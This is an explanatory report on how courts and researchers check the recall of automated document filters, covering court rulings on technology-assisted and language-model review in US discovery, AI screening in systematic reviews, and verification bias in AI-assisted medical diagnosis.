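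The sampling clause may also cause trouble, because the sample size depends on the rate a party assumes. Calculators usually assume 50%, which gives a sample of 2,401 documents, but a party that expected elusion of 3% could use that in the same formula and get 280. If true elusion were 3.5%, which means recall of 33% in the example with 50,000 relevant documents, the larger sample would fail to trigger the duty to confer about 10% of the time, and the smaller one about 35%.

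The protocol also requires the party to report recall, so the other side could object to recall of 42% even if elusion was below 3%. It would be simpler to base the duty on recall, as the Uber order did. If the parties prefer elusion, they can calculate the elusion limit from the richness of their own collection.

### Who chose the terms

These orders don't all carry the same weight, though lawyers often cite them as if they did. A judge who imposes a term over an objection has considered whether the rules justify it, although the decision doesn't bind judges in other cases. Judges imposed the blind rereading in the Uber case and the three-group sample in *Insulin Pricing* this way. *Diisocyanates* is closer to a mixture of imposed and voluntary terms, because Francis rejected validation of TAR alone and the defendants then offered the wider test themselves.

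The parties in *Cerebras* agreed on terms, so the judge did not have to decide whether a party could demand prompts or a 3% trigger. Twigger stresses that nothing in the federal rules required these terms. She suspects the lawyers wanted to avoid expensive disputes like those in the copyright cases against OpenAI, where some of the same lawyers were on the defence side. The 3M compromise was also an agreement. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2025), the parties to a case against the insurer Cigna agreed that their validation protocol was "reasonable and appropriate", so the judge did not have to rule on it.

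In other cases, a judge left a producing party's process alone. The *Biomet* court refused to order a new search without keywords. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* declined to interfere with LinkedIn's review by a language model. In *FTC v. Uber*, the court refused to raise the target because of a deadline. None of these rulings established that the review had found enough of the relevant documents.

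It can be hard to tell from a protocol's text whether the parties agreed to it or the court imposed it. The Uber court told the parties to file the final protocol as a "stipulated order" (an agreed one), even though it had imposed many of the terms. *Broiler Chicken* is a court order with passages that read like a negotiated agreement. Protocols can also influence later cases. The Uber court cited the 3M protocol when it approved the plaintiffs' rereading, and Twigger expects lawyers to use *Cerebras* as a template.

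A few specialists account for much of the apparent agreement between courts, so the orders are not independent endorsements of one method. Grossman was the special master in *Broiler Chicken* and *Walgreen*, the plaintiffs' expert in *Diisocyanates* and Uber's expert in the passenger litigation. Forrest has advised the plaintiffs in the 3M, Uber and insulin cases. Their arguments may be good, but the parties to new cases still disagree. In litigation involving the health-payments company Zelis, the *Joint Progress Report* (2026) lists validation of both search terms and TAR among the issues awaiting a judge in July 2026.

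### The proportionality argument

Rule 26 limits discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges must consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Producing parties argue that a fixed sample size or recall target does not reflect any of these factors.

The argument is strongest in small cases. Reading a *Broiler Chicken* sample takes about 150 hours at the TREC pace. That is little compared with a review of millions of documents, but in a case with 20,000 documents, the sample would mean rereading 15% of the collection. Twigger thinks only parties with plenty of money and sophisticated vendors could comply with a protocol like the one in *Cerebras*.

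Fixed sample sizes can also be too small. If TAR leaves four million documents unread and a sample of 2,000 of them contains five relevant ones, the estimate is 10,000 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 3,200 to 23,300. If the review had found 20,000 relevant documents, recall could be anywhere from 46% to 86%, even before allowing for reviewers' mistakes. A court that orders a 2,000-document sample in every case will get estimates that are much more precise in some cases than in others.

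A fixed recall target has similar problems. Each additional point of recall usually costs more than the last, and the extra documents may be duplicates. The target also doesn't measure how broadly the producing party defines relevance. In *FTC v. Uber*, only about 10% of the documents under review were responsive. Uber blamed broad search terms, while the agency suspected that reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly. Raising the target to 85% would not have settled this dispute, because a party can define relevance narrowly and still find 85% of the documents that fit its definition. The judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 random training documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive.

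Still, a party that claims undue burden needs figures to support the claim. In *Diisocyanates*, some defendants estimated their costs by assuming that they would have to read about 75% of the documents to reach 70% recall. Grossman replied that active learning typically requires reading one or two irrelevant documents for each relevant one. To reach 70% recall in a collection of 100,000 documents, 3% of them relevant, a party would read 75,000 documents under the defendants' assumption and between 4,200 and 6,300 under Grossman's. Francis found the defendants' estimates too unreliable to justify rejecting the plaintiffs' search terms.

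If the parties fix the sample size before anyone sees a result, neither can change it afterwards to suit its case. Uber's vague reference to "reasonably sized" batches would have invited another dispute. *Broiler Chicken* offers a reasonable compromise by setting default sizes but letting a party that finds them disproportionate object promptly, with the special master available to decide.

There are other ways to reduce the burden without giving up the test. The parties in the Cigna case agreed that the company could use one validation sample for two lawsuits, which is sound if both involve the same collection and the same definition of relevance. A court could also specify how precise the recall estimate must be and let the sample size depend on the collection's richness. If the court only needs to know whether recall is high enough, Dimm's multi-stage test would usually require less reading.

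## Who gets to see the validation results

The party that runs the filter usually also draws the validation sample, judges which documents in it are relevant, and reports the result. That party benefits if the sample contains few relevant documents, and a reviewer with a slightly narrow idea of relevance can make the result look better without meaning to. The other side can catch this only if it can see part of the test, and US courts disagree about how much it may see.

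### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In January 2022, LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued the company, alleging that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the two sides negotiated their discovery protocol in 2023. The protocol required each side to disclose whether it intended to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out irrelevant documents, but did not cover review by language models.

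On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them that Relativity's aiR would help review the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final relevance decisions, and that people would check samples from each category of aiR's labels. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that aiR was to review 204,444 documents.

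The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 employees. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model's decisions. She denied all of these requests on June 30.

She allowed the search strings because the plaintiffs had not argued that any of them was too narrow. Two employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, so running aiR on everything would have been expensive. She told both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs come back to court if they still wanted changes. She relied partly on *Biomet*, in which the court had mistaken low elusion for high recall. *Biomet* shows that courts have accepted filtering by keyword before using a model, but it is not evidence that LinkedIn's 25 strings worked.

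eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* quotes her two reasons for refusing the figures. LinkedIn had already done what the protocol required by disclosing that it would use aiR. The request was also "discovery on discovery", meaning an inquiry into how a party searched its files instead of into the facts of the case. Courts generally refuse such inquiries unless the requesting party shows a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and "mere speculation" is not enough. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the set, 204,444 documents.

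Andrew Peck and a colleague at DLA Piper call this the first federal ruling to accept a language model making the final decisions on relevance. But as Berman and colleagues note, the plaintiffs did not challenge that part of the process, so Beeler did not rule on it.

### Proving a gap without the figures

Under the ruling, the plaintiffs must show a deficiency before they can see the elusion estimate, but the estimate may be the only evidence of one. Suppose the model selected 40,000 of the 204,444 documents, and 32,000 of the 40,000 were relevant. The plaintiffs would receive the same 40,000 documents whether elusion was 1% (95% recall) or 10% (66% recall).

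The judge in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* avoided this problem by ordering a random sample of the discard set without first requiring the plaintiffs to name missing categories. However, he was settling the terms of a protocol still under negotiation, whereas the LinkedIn plaintiffs already had a protocol.

Kelly Twigger argues in the Minerva26 article that parties who want these figures should negotiate for them at the start, as the parties in *Cerebras* did. That is a fair criticism of the LinkedIn plaintiffs, who never tried to amend their protocol. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a clause requiring notice of TAR doesn't settle whether the party using TAR must also show that it worked.

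There are good reasons to limit discovery on discovery. If every requesting party could demand it, many lawsuits would involve a second dispute about how the documents were searched. Producing parties also know their own data best, as the New York Law Journal article points out, but that doesn't make them impartial judges of the search results.

Burden is a strong argument against running aiR on several terabytes of files, but a much weaker one against disclosing the figures. LinkedIn already had people checking samples from each category, presumably including the documents the model rejected, so estimating elusion would have taken little extra work. Arguing about the figures afterward would probably have been the larger burden.

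The figures would also have been less useful than the plaintiffs may have hoped. The number of people checking the model does not measure recall, and an overall error rate can be low simply because most documents are irrelevant. An elusion estimate would have helped, but only for the 204,444 documents, not for those the search strings removed.

A requesting party can sometimes prove a gap in another way. In *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE* (2018), also before Beeler, the dispute concerned unreviewed documents containing the code name "Ajax". According to CloudNine, she reasoned that if "Ajax" meant the defendants' dispute with Updateme, documents containing it were probably about Updateme, and the company had requested documents about itself. Because discovery was well advanced, she ordered the defendants to review a random 10% of the unreviewed "Ajax" documents instead of all of them,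 and to produce the relevant ones. A party without a clue like this code name still faces the circular problem.

### FTC v. Uber

Two days after the LinkedIn ruling, another magistrate judge in the same district took a different approach in a case against Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses the company of enrolling consumers in a paid subscription without their consent. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said this was 25% of the total. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the 25% figure left out Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

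Judge Thomas Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target so close to the deadline, but he ordered the company to hand over 300 random training documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive. The two sides disagreed about why only about 10% of the documents under review were responsive, and Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data," eDiscovery Today reports.

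Uber argued that the training documents were protected as work product, a legal protection for a lawyer's preparation of a case. Hixson answered that if marking a document as irrelevant made it work product, marking one as relevant would too, and no review would ever lead to documents being handed to the other side. Uber had cited *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 case in which the plaintiffs complained that the city marked too many documents as non-responsive. Hixson pointed out that the judge in that case had also ordered a sample of 300 documents.

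Uber then suggested drawing the sample from the model's output, while the FTC wanted it from the initial training set. Hixson chose the training set, partly because Uber could deliver that sample by July 10, while a sample of the final output would not be available until the production ended on July 13. If the early decisions turned out to be wrong, he could order Uber to retrain the model.

A sample of 300 rejected documents is large enough to expose a serious disagreement about relevance. Suppose reviewers accepted 10% of the training set and rejected 90%. If the FTC considers 30 of the sampled documents relevant, an estimated 10% of the rejected documents were wrongly rejected, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. Those documents would make up about 9% of the whole set, so by the FTC's standard the reviewers recognised only about 10 of every 19 relevant documents. If the FTC finds none,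 the rule of three limits wrong rejections to about 1% of the rejected documents, and the reviewers recognised at least 92% of the relevant ones.

But people had read all of these documents, so the sample can't show what the model scored too low for anyone to read. A sample of the model's output might have shown that, though too late to change much before the deadline.

Berman and colleagues attribute the result in *Schulte* largely to its protocol and expect courts to differ when the parties have no protocol. The protocol explains part of the contrast, but the FTC's evidence was not obviously more specific than the LinkedIn plaintiffs', since both relied mainly on numbers that seemed too low. Hixson saw the lack of data as a reason to order some, but Beeler refused for lack of evidence.

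Uber's record in discovery may have mattered too. In March, a magistrate judge had ordered it to produce internal documents after the FTC complained that it had received only 72 (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*). In June, a judge said the company had been in "nonstop violation" of a deadline for producing data (Atkins, 2026, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*).

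The disagreement is older than language models. The 2017 *TAR Case Law Primer* by The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, has separate headings for courts that encouraged parties to disclose their training or validation documents, courts that did not require disclosure, and a single case that required it.

### EEOC v. Tesla

Parties can avoid having to prove a deficiency by agreeing on validation before the review starts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, reached such an agreement with Tesla. They submitted it as a proposed order, and Judge Jacqueline Corley approved it on February 7, 2025.

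Tesla had told the EEOC that it might use TAR or generative AI after a keyword search. Under the *Second Stipulated Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), a party that wants such a tool to replace lawyers' relevance decisions must first discuss the tool and process with the other side. The two sides must also try to agree on "a statistically sound methodology to determine the recall rate". The producing party must disclose enough about its tools for the other side to make informed decisions in the negotiation.

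The wording would have covered LinkedIn's use of aiR, and the plaintiffs could have asked about recall without first finding a gap. But the order only requires the parties to try to agree. It doesn't set a sample size or a recall target, or specify who marks the sample or whether the other side may read it. It also requires the parties to discuss how to test the search terms, but as a separate matter, so they could comply without measuring end-to-end recall.

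### An expert's prompts

A ruling from November 2026 went further towards disclosure, though under a different rule. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental group is suing over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to identify relevant documents. A research assistant had run the searches with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

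In May, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that he considered them part of the expert's method. Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). He added that Rule 26 requires an expert's report to disclose the basis for its opinions, including prompts that determined which documents she read.

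This duty applies to experts who testify, so it would not have helped the LinkedIn plaintiffs. Prompts alone don't reveal recall. But the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the reference numbers lawyers put on documents they exchange. If Shell, the opposing party, has the same documents, it could run the prompts and read a sample of what the model left out. A requesting party usually can't do this because it doesn't have the discard set.

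The order may come too late to be much use. The group had told Shell in 2025 that nobody stored the experimental prompts, and E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the group argues the material no longer exists.

### What the other side could check

A requesting party might receive summary figures, read the sample itself, rely on a neutral expert, or look for gaps in what it has received. These options reveal different kinds of failure.

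| Arrangement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary figures | Low recall by the producing party's own marks, and wrong arithmetic | A narrow definition of relevance |
| Reading the sampled discards | Relevant documents that the marker rejected | A sample that was not random, and files that nobody collected |
| A neutral special master | Errors in the draw, the marking or the calculation, if the master checks each one | Files that nobody collected, unless the master also examines the collection |
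| The recipient's own checks | Missing people, periods, attachments and topics that leave a trace | Documents that leave no trace |

Summary figures are the least burdensome results to disclose, but they should include the counts behind each percentage so that readers can judge its precision. Suppose LinkedIn reported elusion of 0.5% for the 164,444 discards in the earlier example, or about 820 missed documents. If that rate came from finding 12 relevant documents in a sample of 2,400, the 95% interval would be roughly 420 to 1,440 missed documents. If it came from finding one in a sample of 200, the interval would be about 20 to 4,500.

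The other side can detect narrow marking only by reading the documents the marker rejected, which the *Broiler Chicken* protocol does not provide. Suppose a sample of 2,400 discards contains 24 relevant documents and the marker accepted only 12. If the other side reads 300 of the 2,388 rejected documents, it has about a 20% chance of seeing none of the other 12 relevant ones. Reading all 2,388 would take about 120 hours at the TREC pace. The FTC's 300 documents are more useful for their purpose because mistakes are probably more common among documents selected for training than at the bottom of a ranking.

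The requesting party has the opposite bias and may call too many documents relevant. The producing party may also object to handing over private material unrelated to the case. A court can limit access to the other side's outside lawyers and exclude privileged documents. The parties may still fight over who does the sampling. The National Law Review describes a case in which the defendants wanted to analyse a random 10–20% of a set of documents themselves, while the plaintiffs wanted to use TAR to help sample the unreviewed ones. The judge scolded both sides for failing to agree.

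Reading every sampled document doesn't prove that the sample was random. If each sample is expected to contain 12 relevant documents, a party that secretly drew five samples and reported the one with the fewest would, on average, report about eight. To prevent this, the producing party can fix the list of discarded documents and then let the other side choose the starting number for the random draw. Anyone with the same list, software and starting number can reproduce the sample.

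A special master can check a sample of the discarded documents without giving them to the other side. The master can also read privileged documents, which the other side can't. In *Winfield*, the judge did some of this work, reading the city's confidential submissions and sample documents before ruling. But a master may misunderstand the case, and paying one to read an entire sample is expensive. It would usually be cheaper for both sides to mark the sample and for the master to read only the documents on which the two sides disagree.

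The recipient can look for missing people, dates and attachments without anyone's permission. ComplexDiscovery also recommends comparing the production with other sources and recording absent email threads. An email without its attachment may point to a processing error. If an employee has about 40 relevant emails in most months and none in March, a phone or an account may be missing, or the employee may have been on leave.

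Finding a gap doesn't guarantee that a court will act on it. The LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for an in-house lawyer's files because those of a business executive who had left in 2021 no longer existed. Beeler called the gap "speculative", because LinkedIn was already producing documents from five other people who had worked on the same business relationships, including two of the executive's supervisors. The plaintiffs also found emails that mentioned text messages, but Beeler refused to order a search of the texts. The protocol excluded texts unless there was good cause to search them, and most of the emails suggested that the texts contained only practical arrangements or material that LinkedIn had already produced.

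Documents from a third party could provide stronger evidence. The companies that negotiated data agreements with LinkedIn should have their own copies of the emails. If the plaintiffs obtained 200 relevant emails from those companies and found only 130 of them in LinkedIn's production, recall for that group would be 65%, and they could show the judge the 70 missing emails. Some might be missing because LinkedIn deleted them years earlier, not because the filter rejected them. The result also wouldn't apply to internal emails, which outsiders don't have and which may use different words.

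## Screening research papers and medical scans

In a systematic review, researchers try to gather all the research on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They search several databases, which may return thousands of titles and abstracts, and screen these to decide which papers to read in full. Often only a few dozen papers qualify. Screening creates a discard set, as document review does, but researchers expect theirs to contain far fewer relevant items.

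Recommended practice is for two people to screen every abstract independently and keep any paper they are unsure about. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three studies of human screeners, in which individuals missed between 10% and 53% of the eligible papers and pairs missed at most about 1%. In the trial reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and a person screening alone missed 13% of relevant studies on average. Waffenschmidt found a smaller median loss of 5% across 23 single screenings, but the worst screening missed 58%.

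### Why a missed paper can matter more than a missed email

In a lawsuit, a producing party only has to make a reasonable search, and courts often accept recall of 70% to 80%. But a systematic review is supposed to cover all the evidence, and doctors may choose treatments based on it. According to *Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs*, the public bodies that assess new treatments have set no numerical threshold for AI screening, but there is a growing consensus that it must have very high sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and miss no important evidence. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in the subject. The recall they expected from AI screening ranged from 85% to 92.5%, although some were confused about what recall meant.

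Whether a missed paper changes a review's conclusion depends on the paper. Many reviews combine the results of separate trials into a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here, yᵢ is the effect found in each trial and wᵢ is its weight, usually 1 ÷ (standard error)², so large and precise trials count for more. Suppose there are ten trials of a blood-pressure drug. Nine are small, with a standard error of 3 points each, and their average reduction is 4 points. The tenth is large, with a standard error of 1 point, and shows no effect. It has as much weight as the other nine together, so the pooled reduction is 2 points.

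Recall is 90% whether the screeners miss one typical small trial or the large one. Missing the small trial lowers the pooled reduction from 2 points to 1.9, a change no doctor would notice, but missing the large one doubles it to 4.

### How high accuracy can hide a useless filter

Many tests of language-model screening report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) shows how misleading this measure is by reanalysing an earlier test of 18 models on three medical reviews. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant. Gemma 7B, a small model, selected none of them and still had an accuracy of 96%, because nearly all the papers were irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the 172, but its accuracy was only 92% because it also selected 281 irrelevant papers.

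Madeyski and his co-authors recommend reporting "lost evidence", which is 1 − recall, and giving a missed paper more weight than an irrelevant one that somebody has to read. If each missed paper counts as much as 10 irrelevant ones, Llama's total is 90 × 10 + 281, or 1,181, and Gemma's is 1,720. The choice of 10 is a judgement. If a missed paper counted more than about 45 times as much as an irrelevant one, reading all 4,500 papers would be better than using either model.

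Those models were small and are now old, and 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review missed more than half of the relevant papers. But the choice of measure also matters when a better model is available. In a software-engineering review with 9,695 papers, Madeyski and colleagues found that the most accurate of nine models missed 63% of the relevant papers, while the model that scored best on their cost-weighted measure missed 6%.

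Choosing a prompt by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can cause a similar problem. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) reports 12,360 runs with 515 prompts on four reviews. Average recall was 84%, but the prompts with the best F1 scores had a recall of only 72%. They scored higher because they let through fewer irrelevant papers, but in a real review they would have excluded more than a quarter of the relevant ones.

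Precision also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the share of relevant papers in the test set. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on 23 Cochrane Library reviews, beginning with a development set balanced between relevant and irrelevant papers. A model that correctly classifies 95% of relevant papers and 95% of irrelevant papers has a precision of 95% when half the papers are relevant, but 16% when only 1% are.

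### The strongest results

The otto-SR system uses language models to screen studies, extract data and judge study quality. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), its developers compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system found 96.7% of the eligible studies, while the researchers found 81.7%. Both rejected about the same share of ineligible studies (97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers).

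Other recent tests give a wider range. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) compares three general-purpose models on five reviews. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme that tested AI against completed reviews and measured "practical sensitivity".

| System | Titles and abstracts | Recall |
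|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 32,357 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11,389 | 90–100%, depending on the review |
| Qwen 2.5 | 11,389 | 77–89%, depending on the review |
| Two-year programme | 20,594 | 89–98% |

Recall depends only on the relevant records, so these tests are less precise than their total record counts make them look. The five reviews in the second and third rows had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. A model that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

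Developers may also have tuned their prompts on the papers they used for the test. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests, including tests of data extraction and other tasks. In all but one of the tests (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test set before they adjusted the prompt. Some may have locked it without saying so, but readers can't tell which results to trust. Testing on published reviews is also a problem because their lists of included studies may have been in the model's training data. The prompt study avoided this by using reviews published after its models' training had ended.

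### The original reviewers' list as the answer key

Nearly all of these tests measure recall against the studies that human reviewers selected. In otto-SR's screening test, the answer key was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers. If those reviewers missed an eligible study, it counts as a false alarm when the model finds it and as a correct rejection when the model misses it too.

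Suppose there are 100 eligible studies and the original reviewers found 80. A model that finds 77 of those 80 has a measured recall of about 96%. Its true recall could be anything from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 20 it found. Comparing the model with new human screeners against the same list of 80 has the same weakness. It also favours whichever makes mistakes most like those of the original reviewers.

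The otto-SR team's second test shows how incomplete the lists can be. The team ran the system on all 12 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library, with 146,276 records, and had two people check every case where it disagreed with the original reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The team was also updating the reviews, so some of the extra 50 studies may have appeared after the original searches, and the original reviews did not necessarily miss all 50.

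After people had verified the data from the extra studies, adding it made the pooled result statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and no longer significant in one.

The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. For 12 reviews, this probably means that nine lost nothing and three lost at least one study. The true number of missed studies may be higher, because the checkers looked only at records on which the system and the original authors disagreed, and would not have seen a study that both had rejected. Checking a random sample of the records that both had rejected would have helped to estimate how many studies were missed this way.

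### What the guidance requires

Flemyng (2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish systematic reviews or guide the people who write them. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must keep people involved in overseeing it. They also have to report:

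- the tool's name and version, and the date they used it
- what they used it for
- why they believe it works for this particular review
- its limitations
- any interest they have in it, financial or otherwise.

If authors are unsure whether a tool suits their topic, they may need to try it first. The statement mentions tools tested only on English-language papers as one possible source of bias. It does not set a minimum recall or require anyone to check the excluded records.

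The four organisations support a more detailed set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, states that any use of AI in screening "requires validation within the review", so a good result on another review is not enough. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how well a tool should perform. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, adds that review authors should consider not using a tool if they can't audit its output or if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context.

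Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* interprets the rule for users of the company's screening software. Review authors can check every decision, or they can rely on the software if they validate it within the review and it performs adequately, for instance about as well as people. To estimate recall, they must check some excluded records, but neither Nested Knowledge nor the RAISE presentations specify how many.

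A convincing check may require most of the reading the tool was meant to save. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records. The tool selects 500, of which 50 turn out to be relevant, and rejects 4,500. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 930 random rejects and find nothing relevant. To show 95% recall, they would have to rule out even three missed papers, which means reading about 2,840 of the 4,500. In legal discovery, collections are larger and recall targets are lower, so the sample needed is a much smaller share of the rejects.

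Reviewers can use the model as a second screener, so that no paper is excluded without a person reading its abstract. Flemyng's statement suggests this for rapid reviews that would otherwise have only one screener. A paper goes forward if either the person or the model selects it. If the person misses 13% of relevant papers and the model misses 10%, both miss 1.3%, provided that their mistakes are independent. If the model misses only papers that the person also misses, both miss 10%. This saves no time compared with a single human screener, but the model takes the place of a second person.

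Cochrane reviews already exclude some records that nobody has read. *Lifestyle and dietary interventions for Ménière's disease* used a classifier to estimate how likely each record was to describe a randomised controlled trial. The review set the cut-off at the score that was supposed to keep 99% of such trials and excluded everything below it on the assumption that it was something else. Two people then screened the remaining records, and the review also checked the reference lists of the papers it found for further trials. This is a reasonable use of a filter because the distinction is narrow and well tested. But the 99% comes from the classifier's earlier calibration, not from a sample of the records it removed from this review.

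Cochrane is now comparing AI tools with human screeners inside real reviews. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (2026) describes a design that lets researchers add or drop tools as results come in. They will count the errors and measure their effects, which should show how often a missed paper changes a review's conclusion. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge as the first two tools and planned to have results in late 2026.

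### When rereading doesn't settle the answer

An expert can usually decide whether a discarded paper belongs in the review by reading it, but a radiologist who looks again at a discarded scan may still not know whether the patient is ill, because the disease may not be visible. Finding out may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. Doctors don't perform biopsies on thousands of apparently healthy people, so they mostly learn the true diagnosis of patients whom the test flagged.

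Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about cancer in men with lower levels.

Suppose an AI system reads scans from 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. Doctors examine all 1,000 flagged patients and find that 90 have the disease. They also examine 300 of the 9,000 patients the system did not flag and find that one has it.

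| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Patients examined | 1,000 | 300 |
| Diseased, among those examined | 90 | 1 |
| Estimated diseased, in the whole group | 90 | 30 |

If the doctors count only the patients they examined, the system found 90 of 91 cases, a sensitivity of 99%. But the one missed case came from a sample of 300 of the 9,000 patients, so it represents 30 cases in that group. The system therefore found about 90 of 120 cases, or 75%.

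The same mistake makes the system look worse at recognising healthy people. Of the 1,209 healthy patients the doctors examined, the system had cleared only 299, a specificity of 25%. Weighting changes the estimate to about 8,970 of 9,880, or 91%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the disease rate among the patients whom doctors examined to calculate the expected number of cases among the rest. The article extends the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer, which requires a separate calculation for each combination of test results. With one test, the arithmetic is the same as combining the number of documents found with an elusion sample.

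Lawyers can draw their sample at random, but doctors usually examine unflagged patients for a reason. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those examined are no more likely to be ill than the others. If the 300 patients came back because they had symptoms, the disease was probably more common among them, and the estimate of 30 missed cases would be too high. Researchers can use weighting to correct for symptoms if doctors recorded them and examined enough patients without symptoms. If doctors examined no one without symptoms, weighting can't correct the estimate.

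Even with a random sample, the corrected figure is very uncertain when it depends on one patient. Estimated sensitivity would have been 100% if the doctors had found no cases among the 300, and 60% if they had found two. The 95% interval for one case in 300 is consistent with one to about 166 missed cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 99%. The simulation study that discusses the PSA test concludes that the usual corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as there will be for any good test.

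Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that the bias was present but unrecognised in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

### AI that rules out normal X-rays

Some hospitals want AI to identify normal chest X-rays so that radiologists don't have to read them. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports a test on 522 X-rays. The software flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 97%, and cleared 346 of the 458 normal ones. If radiologists had skipped everything it cleared, they would have read two-thirds fewer X-rays and missed two abnormal ones, about 0.6% of those skipped. Because the test included only 64 abnormal X-rays, the 95% confidence interval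 for sensitivity is wide, from 89% to nearly 100%.

The article also cites a Danish study of similar software that had a higher sensitivity, 99.1%, but cleared only 28% of normal X-rays. The patients were sicker, and about 72% of their X-rays were abnormal. Out of 1,000 such X-rays, the software would clear about 85, of which six or seven, or nearly 8%, would be abnormal. That share is many times higher than in the first study, despite the better sensitivity. A hospital can't predict how many abnormal X-rays will be in its discard set from sensitivity alone.

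In both cases, the accuracy of the number of missed abnormalities also depends on the accuracy of the reference diagnoses. In the first study, radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. If they and the software overlooked the same faint tumour, the X-ray would count as correctly cleared. The article also suggests that some of the false alarms may have been real but harmless findings, such as old rib fractures, that the radiologists did not consider worth following up.

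A hospital that uses such a system will need to keep checking cleared X-rays, which is difficult where disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of chest X-rays with abnormalities between 1% and 20%. At 1%, software as good as in the first study would clear about 7,480 of 10,000 X-rays, including three abnormal ones. Radiologists would have to reread about 2,400 cleared X-rays to find one of the three. Linking cleared X-rays to later cancer diagnoses would be cheaper and would also reveal tumours that a radiologist would have missed, although some may have developed after the X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), which considers whether UK hospitals could let AI report these X-rays alone, calls for robust monitoring after a system goes into use and notes that no framework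 exists for deciding who is accountable for its errors.

### Rejected job applicants

Filters that screen job applicants are harder to test, because a rejected applicant has no performance in the job to measure. By contrast, a doctor could in principle find out whether a patient whom the software cleared has a tumour.

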